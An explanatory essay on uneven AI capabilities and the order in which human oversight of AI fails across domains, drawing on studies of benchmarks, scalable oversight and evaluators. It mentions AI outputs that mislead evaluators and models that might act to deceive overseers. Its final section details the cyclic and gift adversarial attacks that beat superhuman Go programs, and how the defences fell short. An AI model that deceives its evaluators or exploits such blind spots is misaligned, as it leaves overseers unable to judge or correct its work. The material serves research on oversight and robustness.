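# Uneven AI capabilities and the order in which human oversight fails across domains

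## What it means for human oversight to fail in a domain

In human oversight of AI, people judge what AI systems produce. They decide which answers to reward during training, which systems pass a test and which work gets used. This depends on their ability to tell good work from bad. AI systems are now far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others that look no harder, so people may lose that ability in one field years before they lose it in another. They may also lose it nearly everywhere at about the same time.

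In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow, produced by one of its AI models. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians who believe the proof is correct have found it very hard to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from the year before and also a large language model, did worse than the average person on a set of visual puzzles that involve working out the rule linking a few small coloured grids and applying it again. Almost anyone can mark an answer to one of those puzzles, but only a small number of specialists can even try to check the proof. Does the difficulty with the proof mean that similar difficulty is close in law, medicine and software, or is it mostly specific to mathematics?

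### Jagged capability profiles

Researchers call an AI system's capability profile jagged when the system is much better than people at some tasks and worse than people at others that people find equally hard. These tasks may be in different domains (subject areas or lines of work, such as mathematics, software or medicine), or they may be part of the same person's daily work.

The image comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, which reports a field experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. It appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026. The researchers first measured how well each consultant performed, then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4 (OpenAI's strongest model at the time), or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing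 prompts. One task was product innovation, which involved thinking up ideas, analysing a market and writing a persuasive pitch. The other was a brand strategy case that required consultants to reconcile figures in a spreadsheet with hard-to-spot clues in interview notes.

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that on the innovation work, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. On the brand case, consultants were less accurate with GPT-4. Those without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and only 60% for those who also had the introduction to prompting. The average loss across the two AI groups was about 19 percentage points. GPT-4 had processed the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the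 interviews, and the consultants tended to follow it to the wrong conclusion. They had no obvious sign that they had moved from a task GPT-4 could do to one it could not.

The experiment is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because GPT-4 is several generations old and a current model might well solve the brand case. It holds up better as evidence about the consultants, who had the skill to find the right answer but found it less often when they were shown a plausible wrong one.

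Jaggedness is also relative to people. A system looks uneven because its strengths and weaknesses fall in different places from ours, and Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn that comparison into a number. For each task they take the system's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread:

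z = (x − μ) / σ

Each z-score is capped at some limit, for example 3 in either direction, so that one score far above human level cannot dominate the rest. On the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, the human average is 6.24 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which gives z = 1.99. On the grid puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, which gives z = −1.02. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across all the tasks, which is 1.50 for these two. For the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, the z-scores are 2.29 and 0.47, and the index falls to 0.91.

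Two tests are far too few to establish a trend, and Morris and colleagues offer them only to illustrate the method. The comparison is also uneven, because only the mathematics baseline comes from people who are already good at the task. But the example shows that a weakness can disappear within one model generation. Other gaps have lasted longer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of just 12% for robots at real household tasks. The formula would also give an index of zero, meaning perfectly smooth, to a system that beat people by the same wide margin at everything, even though such a system would probably be very hard to oversee.

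### Why people grade AI outputs

An evaluator is the person or group who judges whether an AI output is good, using whatever tools they have. For example, a mathematician with software that checks proofs line by line is a much stronger evaluator than the same mathematician working by hand.

Evaluators' judgements have three main uses: training, testing and approval. In training, developers show people two answers to the same question, record which they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. If the raters prefer convincing wrong answers, training will make such answers more common. In testing, a developer marks a model's outputs against an answer key of stored reference answers or tests, which somebody has to write correctly. In approval, an engineer reads code before it joins a product, or a doctor reads a draft diagnosis before acting on it, and any mistake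 the doctor misses reaches a patient.

All three get harder once the system is better at the work than the person checking it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) considers systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The supervision can take the form of labels, reward signals or written critiques, and it has to keep working after the system has surpassed its supervisors.

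Researchers find it hard to run experiments on a problem that arises fully only with systems more capable than any expert. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Ordinary participants then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or their published writings. Experts evaluate the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training, who may not consult clinicians or medical books, try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice.

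Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with two sets of multiple-choice questions, which let them replace the experts with an answer key. One set, MMLU, comes largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, asks about short stories of around 5,000 words. These stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes. Five people worked on each set, answering 100 questions with a chat assistant that often made mistakes. Their scores with the assistant were about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant's alone and up to 36 points higher than their own unaided scores.

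That was encouraging, but the samples were tiny. The researchers also excluded one participant from each group who did far better than the others without help (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY), because the design requires participants who lack the knowledge or time to do well alone. The larger problem is that sandwiching needs someone more capable than the model to grade the results. Once a model surpasses the best experts, nobody can do that, so we would have to trust that a method that worked in the experiment still works.

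Oversight fails in a domain when evaluators' judgements no longer reliably separate good AI outputs from bad ones, whether or not anyone has noticed. A reviewer can be right almost all the time and still fail completely in this sense. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them bad, and a reviewer approves them all. The reviewer is right 99% of the time but catches none of the bad outputs. The reviewer's accuracy would rise further as the system improved, because fewer of the approved outputs would be bad.

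Whether oversight has failed depends on who is judging and how much is at stake. A radiologist can grade scans that a layperson cannot. An error rate that would be tolerable in reviewing advertising copy would be alarming in checking drug doses. Oversight has failed in a whole domain when the best evaluators anyone can practically assemble, with their tools, no longer judge the AI's work well enough for the use in question.

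### Four ways an evaluator falls short

An evaluator has reached a competence limit when they cannot tell good answers from bad ones even with ample time. For example, someone who has never studied pharmacology could not tell which of two confident answers to a professional exam question about drug interactions is better, even with another hour to read them.

Oversight reaches a capacity limit when evaluators can tell good output from bad but don't have time to judge all of it. The story questions in the 2022 experiment are an example. A fluent adult reader could answer them after reading the whole story, but five minutes was too short to read it.

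Feedback delay is the time between an output and the event that shows whether it was right. For example, if an AI system recommends where a city should build its flood defences for the next thirty years, even capable engineers with plenty of time to review the recommendation will have to wait for floods to learn whether it was right.

Lastly, the output can mislead or persuade the evaluator. The consultants with GPT-4 could have solved the brand case, but many accepted a polished analysis that was wrong. Nobody designed GPT-4 to fool them, and a system that did work against its evaluators would presumably be better at misleading them. Bowman and colleagues say that oversight methods will have to handle models that act to mislead people.

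These limits are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Adding reviewers relieves a capacity limit, but not a competence limit if the new reviewers know no more than the old ones. Better training improves competence but does not shorten feedback delays. Persuasion may be the hardest of the four to remedy, because a second reader of the same persuasive text may be misled in the same way as the first. The limits can also worsen one another. A tired reviewer with too much to read is easier to persuade, and a long feedback delay keeps people from finding out that they lacked competence.

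### Better than people, beyond grading, and harmful

Three claims can each be true without the others: that AI is better than people at a task, that people cannot grade its output, and that harm follows. Discussions of this subject often treat them as one claim.

In chess, people can still check the results of programs that play far better than they do. A computer beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, and programs have long been better than any human player (they later overtook people at Go, too). Yet a beginner who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. Judging a single move is harder, and even a grandmaster may not see the reason for a program's choice, but anyone who doubts the program can play the game out and see who wins. Chess has high verifiability, which means that checking an output is reliable and takes little effort compared with producing it. The programs' superiority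 has not caused a disaster, and people still play and use the programs to prepare.

On the brand case, GPT-4 did worse than the consultants using it, and they still failed to grade its work correctly. So oversight can fail even when an AI system is worse at a task than its users.

A failure of oversight leads to harm only when a bad output gets past the evaluators and someone acts on it in a situation where doing so causes damage. If the outputs happen to be good, oversight can fail for a long time without causing harm, and nobody has much reason to investigate. Harm can also occur while oversight is working well, as when a company's reviewers find a fault and the company releases the product anyway.

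### One broad wave, or one domain after another

On one view, people will lose the ability to judge AI work in most domains within a short period. The same few causes, chiefly more computing power and better training methods, improve AI systems at many tasks together. A general factor is a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in AI systems' scores across many tests. If such a factor explains most of what these systems can do, a system that has surpassed the experts in one demanding field will soon surpass them in the rest. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed a similar view in November 2026, after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, made with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him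 as expecting the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". His claim doesn't cover the many kinds of human work that can't be tested this way.

The other view is that oversight will fail domain by domain, over years, with early failures serving as warnings for later ones. Its supporters can point to the uneven capabilities of AI systems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics will still struggle to plan a wedding, but treats the opposite as equally possible. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, though they say it may be a passing stage on the way to more general systems. Domains also differ in how people check work. Mathematics has proof-checking software, some branches of medicine have only a few specialists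 able to judge a difficult case, and a forecast about events thirty years away can't be checked until then.

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating how evenly AI capability rises with how evenly people lose the ability to grade AI work. The first is a property of the systems, while the second depends on the evaluators and the checks available to them, so the answers could easily differ. If capability rose at the same rate everywhere, oversight could still fail first in the domains where checking is hardest. If capability stayed as uneven as it was in 2023, oversight could still fail in many domains at once because of a limit all evaluators share, such as the number of hours in a day or a tendency to be persuaded by well-made arguments.

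## Does AI capability rise together or domain by domain?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. When developers release an AI model, they usually publish its scores on a dozen or more benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. If AI capabilities rise together, models that do well on one benchmark should also do well on the others, and anyone can check this against the published scores.

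### How closely benchmark scores move together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a mathematics test as to its rank on another coding test.

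These figures may overstate how closely the benchmarks agree. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and some benchmarks cover many years of releases. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one, so benchmarks that span many years correlate highly whatever they measure.

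Principal component analysis examines all the benchmarks at once, using a table with a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark. It finds a weighted sum of the columns that gives each model a single score and preserves as much as possible of the differences between models. If all the benchmarks rose and fell together, this one score would be enough to reconstruct the whole table. The analysis then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that preserves as much as possible of the remaining differences, and so on. Each weighted sum is called a component, and its share of the variance is the share of the differences it accounts for.

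In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component accounts for about half the variance in models' benchmark scores. Its main benchmarks all have positive and fairly similar weights, so it works much like an average, and Epoch AI calls it general capability. The next component is hard to distinguish from what random numbers in a table of the same size would produce. Models that score high on it are good at long computer tasks and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

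Other researchers found that the main component explains a larger share of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% across 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (the same model with different settings counts more than once). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's correlations would lead us to expect about the same share. If 15 benchmarks all had a correlation of 0.73 with one another, the largest component would explain (1 + 14 × 0.73) / 15, or 75%, of the variance. Epoch AI's figure of a half may be lower because it comes from a broader set of benchmarks that includes video, games and computer use, with estimates filling in the missing scores.

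Zhu also tested how much of the pattern comes from newer models being better at everything. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in models' scores on the main factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the size of that fall is very uncertain and could be zero. Removing the trend is useful for comparing models released at the same time, but whether people lose the ability to grade AI work everywhere at once is a question about change over time, and the one-wave view predicts that benchmarks improve together.

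The pattern may be changing. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and analysed each group separately on four benchmarks. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. The drop would be important if it held up, but the later group contains only four models. Zhu's much larger set, from July 2026, shows no sign that the general factor has broken up.

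None of these numbers measures how AI compares with people. Suppose three models score 20%, 30% and 40% on a law test and 80%, 85% and 90% on a chemistry test, and human experts average 60% on both. The scores on the two tests are perfectly correlated, yet every model is far below the experts in law and far above them in chemistry. Models can therefore show a strong general factor and still be very uneven relative to people. The general factor suggests that scores in different domains will keep rising together, but it doesn't show how far each is from the human level.

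### One underlying ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor, "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, and developers do all that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

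Benchmark scores would look much the same whether AI capability rises together or domain by domain. A developer could release a model that beats its predecessor on every benchmark by having one team raise a common ability, or by having fifty teams each improve one skill on a growing budget. Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for over a century. Human test scores also have a general factor, which typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, but as Krakauer explains, one can accept that statistical pattern and still deny that a single mental capacity causes it. Different tests might instead draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills.

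In a deep world, training a model to write better code would also bring it closer to the point where doctors and lawyers can't grade its work, whether or not the developer intended that. In a contingent world, the order in which oversight fails would depend heavily on where developers spend money, and experts could still be able to grade AI work for years in a domain that nobody paid to improve.

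Epoch AI treats the Claude-like component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on specialised training data, though developers might spend as much even if such training improved models at everything. Earlier AI systems provide evidence for both views. AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else, while early language models trained only to predict text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

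A more recent case is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games whose rules players must work out, up from a previous record of 7.8%. The organisation that runs the test attributed the gain to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, the model improved far less over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. It did very well on a game with common mechanics, but worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with the model having been trained on data from that genre of puzzle. This is weak evidence, because Witness is a single private test and nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training data contained.

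A better test would be to give models a benchmark that measures something unusual and see whether the scores still track general capability. But outsiders don't know what models were trained on, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

### Four scales with people on them

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to place people and AI models on the same scale. It started with the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model one ability score and each benchmark one difficulty score, and added human test-takers. This worked badly for some tests. Most people do almost perfectly on simple visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. One difficulty score per test can't fit both patterns. In September 2026, the lab's researchers replaced the single scale with four separate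 scales.

In their statistical model, every test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it draws on each ability, and a difficulty b. The expected score is:

score = g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and g is the score from guessing, for example 0.25 on a test with four options per question. The test-takers include AI models and nine tiers of people, from the average human up to committees of domain experts. The researchers derived the four abilities by fitting the model to the scores, then named each one after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

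| Axis | Typical tests | Best AI models, end of August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Hard chemistry, biology, physics and mathematics questions | Above every human tier | Already crossed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software work and freelance projects | Level with skilled generalists | Above committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Above average people, near skilled generalists | Level with domain experts by spring 2027, above top performers by mid-2028 |
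| Legacy question answering | Older tests on which most models score about 90% | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on current models | None |

On these estimates, AI passes the best people on the science tests at least two years before it passes them on visual puzzles. The science result is less impressive than it looks, because the tests reward recall across a whole field. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and chemistry experts averaged 43%, probably because each expert knows only part of chemistry well. The lab had already cautioned that "expert level" in its single-scale version means matching experts' accuracy on closed-ended test questions.

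The forecasts are fragile, partly because the data are sparse. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. The fitting procedure didn't settle on one answer until the researchers added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill and that a new release in a model family is usually better than the last. Even with these assumptions, four of ten runs settled on a different solution, in which AI is about to overtake every human tier on agentic tasks but is still below the average person on puzzles. The human scores for agentic tasks come from a handful of measurements, and all the dates assume that recent trends continue in a straight line.

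Scores published since then allow a rough check on the puzzle axis. One of the benchmarks that define it is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with small coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. According to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% in October, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 95.8%. The best model's error rate more than halved in four months, from 9.6% to 4.2%.

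Spring 2027 therefore looks late for AI to match experts on this kind of puzzle, although the axis also draws on other tests. ARC-AGI-2 also has very little room left to separate a good model from an outstanding one. A gap expected to last until 2028 in the lab's main forecast may close much sooner.

### Ordinary work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026) tested AI on ordinary work, whereas most benchmarks are exams or programming exercises. It used more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations, all at least partly text-based. An AI model wrote realistic examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation, who didn't know that AI had written the answers, gave them more than 60,000 ratings. An answer counted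 as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

The "waves" and "tides" in the title describe two ways success can vary with task length. In a crashing wave, models succeed at almost every task up to some length and fail at almost every longer one, so progress suddenly makes a new range of task lengths feasible. In a rising tide, success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, and progress raises success rates at every length. Mertens and colleagues measured this with a logistic regression whose slope is the change in the log-odds of success when a task takes ten times as long. They found a slope of −0.27, which means a model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 53% of ten-hour ones.

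The slope was −1.08 for the software and research tasks that METR uses for its time horizons, which would take the same model from 60% to about 34%. Mertens and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the difference:

- METR's tasks include very short ones that models nearly always get right. Leaving these out changed the slope only to −0.99.
- Workers may have misjudged how long tasks take, which would flatten the curve. To explain the whole difference, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5.
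- Averaging over many models could hide steep curves for individual ones. Separate curves for each model were mostly no steeper.

They think the most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. One subtle bug may make a program fail completely, and a longer program has more places for bugs, but a long report with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable.

The results across occupations are the strongest evidence among the studies here that AI improves across many kinds of text-based work at once. The success rate ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair (only the text-based parts of those jobs), a fairly narrow range for such different work. Newer models improved by broadly similar amounts in most occupational groups. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to over 70% between the second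 quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88 to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, which they describe as an upper bound.

However, the tasks were tidier than real work and didn't require finding missing documents or negotiating with colleagues. Each was described in about 150 words that included all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in under 700 words.

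The study is also hard to apply to oversight because success depended on the rater's judgement. If raters miss more faults in answers to longer tasks, the curve will look flatter than it should. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models succeed on 60% of short tasks and 40% of long ones. Raters accept all the good answers, plus 10% of the bad short-task answers and 35% of the bad long-task ones. The measured success rates would be 64% and 61%, so a real drop of 20 points would appear as a drop of 3. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, but when an experiment relies on human graders, researchers can't easily distinguish an AI that has improved from one whose mistakes have become harder to spot.

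### Why some domains may stay behind

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects AI's unevenness to last. Her *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives as the most important reason that training works best where answers are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and is rewarded for good attempts, which makes similar attempts more likely. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a program has to pass a set of tests, a computer can give the reward without a person reading the work. Developers can then repeat the process as often as their computing budget allows.

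Much other work has no such signal. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and the result may be due to luck. Toner also mentions choosing summer camps for two or three children. This doesn't take great intellect, but it involves reviews, dates, friends and preferences that are hard to turn into a score. Developers can still train models on people's ratings, but these are slow and expensive to collect.

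Her other reasons concern the settings AI works in. A model can read a codebase in full because it is text, while a university finance officer relies on several awkward computer systems, out-of-date guidance and knowing whom to call. An AI research assistant working for a scientist rarely faces anyone trying to trick it, but a military system or a public website does. Some work is also physical, such as laboratory research that requires building and adjusting equipment by hand.

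Toner thinks AI could eventually be better than people at most or all tasks. The main counterargument, which she accepts may be right, is that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves and find ways to fix their own weaknesses. Skills that models learn on checkable problems might also carry over to other work. The MIT results fit that possibility, because models improved at many office tasks that have no automatic answer checker.

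If Toner is right about training, AI will tend to become superhuman first in domains where people have the best tools for judging it. An automatic checker that rewards a model during training can also help people check its work afterwards. In domains without a checker, AI improves more slowly, but evaluators may have so little to judge its work by that they lose the ability to grade it while it is still much less capable. The order in which AI overtakes people could therefore be quite different from the order in which oversight fails.

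### Work that no benchmark covers

Every benchmark consists of tasks that somebody could grade when it was built, so the domains where oversight is weakest hardly appear in the data behind these correlations. Nobody has built a benchmark of thirty-year flood-defence plans, for example. A general factor across mathematics, coding and science exams shows that capability rises together across gradable tasks, but we can only guess whether this holds for tasks that nobody can grade.

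The bias probably makes progress look more even than it is. Developers can train models on tasks with clear answers, and researchers can build benchmarks from similar tasks, so training and benchmarks concentrate on the same part of human work. Krakauer notes that AI companies also optimise their models for known benchmarks, which doesn't happen with the tests psychologists give to people. Scores on a dozen well-known benchmarks may rise together partly because developers track all of them.

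Benchmarks also stop being informative once most models score close to 100%, so researchers replace them with harder ones. The replacements have to be difficult for AI but still gradable by people, and such tasks get harder to find as models improve. If people lost the ability to grade some kind of work, researchers might stop measuring it, and the problem would not show up in benchmark scores.

### From capability to the date of failure

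A simple calculation shows how capability and evaluators' limits combine. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a single number, A, describes how capable AI is today, and evaluators in each domain can reliably judge AI work up to some level L. If AI gains r points a year, then:

years until oversight fails = (L − A) / r

Suppose the gap between L and A is 5 points in one domain, 15 in a second and 30 in a third, and AI gains 15 points a year in all three. Oversight then fails after 4, 12 and 24 months respectively. The failures are spread over 20 months even though AI improves at the same steady rate in every domain. If that rate doubles to 30 points a year, oversight fails after 2, 6 and 12 months, and the spread halves to 10 months. With fast enough progress, institutions that take a year to change anything would experience the separate failures as a single event.

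Evaluators can also improve. If better tools and training raise their limits by 5 points a year, AI closes the gap at only 10 points a year, and oversight fails later, after 6, 18 and 36 months. If evaluators improved as fast as AI, oversight would never fail. AI capability also rises in steps, as new models are released. A release that added 16 points would take AI past both the 5-point and the 15-point limits on the same day.

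Uneven AI progress can widen or narrow the gaps between the dates when human oversight fails in different domains. Suppose AI gains 30 points a year in mathematics, where proof-checking software gives evaluators a 30-point lead, and 5 points a year in business strategy, where evaluators have a 5-point lead. Oversight would fail in both domains after one year.

The projected months depend on how much capability a point represents. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that distances on such an index depend on modelling assumptions, so a step from 130 to 140 need not be the same size as one from 150 to 160. Stretching part of the scale would change the projected dates but not their order, as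 long as a single number describes AI's level in every domain. Nobody has measured L in points for any domain, and doing so would take experiments on evaluators as well as on models.

The table below separates how AI improves from what limits the people judging it.

| | Evaluators share the same limits | Evaluators' limits differ by domain |
|---|---|---|
| **AI improves at a common pace** | Oversight fails in most domains at about the same time. | Oversight fails in one domain after another, starting where evaluators have the smallest lead. |
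| **AI improves unevenly** | If the limit is a level of skill, failures follow AI's strengths. If it is reading time or susceptibility to persuasion, one AI ability could defeat evaluators in many domains at once. | Failures usually come at different times, in an order that is hard to predict. |

A single broad wave is the natural result in only one of the four combinations, the one with both common AI progress and shared human limits. For text-based work that people can grade, the benchmark correlations and the MIT study favour a roughly common pace of improvement, although how far AI is ahead of or behind people varies widely. The top row is therefore more likely than the bottom one, at least for this kind of work, but benchmark scores can't show which column is right.

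## Go: superhuman play with gaps that amateurs can exploit

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Later programs are much stronger, and people have had ten years to learn how well they can judge systems that outplay them. In that time, researchers have also found a strategy that a strong amateur can learn and use to beat the best of these programs.

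### The game and the programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to enclose more territory than the other. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes it from the board. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and much of the skill in Go lies in telling which groups are alive.

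KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates who will win. The search then explores sequences of moves, using the network to choose which to follow and to evaluate the resulting positions. Each visit adds one position to the search, so the number of visits per move measures how much the program calculates before it plays. In 2022 KataGo's best network played like one of Europe's top 100 players without search and, with 4,096 visits per move, far better than any human. It had learned by self-play, playing against itself and adjusting the network to make winning moves more likely.

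### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and played against fixed versions of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It ran KataGo's network to predict replies when searching ahead, but had no access to the network's weights. Because the adversary would have learned little from losing every game, the researchers started it against an early, weak version of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it on to later versions and then let KataGo search more before each move.

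A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use, a trick that had little to do with playing well. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early and repeated the training. This time the adversary found what they call the cyclic attack.

In this attack, the adversary makes a small group in an area that KataGo largely controls. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, and a human player would take one of them. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until a move or two before the capture, when it is too late.

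With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this adversary. More search helped, but the adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo had a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games when it had ten million. Searching ten million visits takes over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

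The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. The adversary's wins must come from a specific weakness in KataGo, because a player that was better than KataGo overall would also beat the amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* puts him at sixth dan amateur, roughly the level of an international master in chess, which is well below a professional but much better than most players. The project's web page *Human games* records that he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS, a custom version of KataGo. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points left to win. He even won after giving the program nine handicap stones, which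 are placed on the board before play begins. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

The attack also works on other programs, although the trained adversary transferred poorly. It won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. People who understood the attack did much better. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it had 100,000 visits per move, and other players have used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

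### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix its vulnerability to cyclic attacks by starting some of its training games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) from positions in which such an attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the new networks.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against KataGo's best network from December 2023. One of them found a different weakness, which it exploits with what the paper calls the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then has to capture one back. But the adversary has set up the board so that the recapture would recreate an earlier position, which Go forbids. Without the recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games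 when KataGo had 512 visits, more than KataGo needs to outplay any human, but it worked less well against deeper search.

Another adversary used a new version of the cyclic attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the training games in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues responded with an adversary that builds a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

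The second defence automated this contest. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its ordinary strength. With a moderate amount of search, the final network beat all the earlier adversaries almost every time. But a new adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much computing power as the defence. At 4,096 visits, that adversary won only 4%. The adversary from the ninth round did better against deep search, winning 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

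The third defence replaced the type of neural network. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which build up their assessment of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for telling whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it matches top human players at 32,768 visits, while the project's page, *Vision transformer*, describes it as just short of superhuman. A cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

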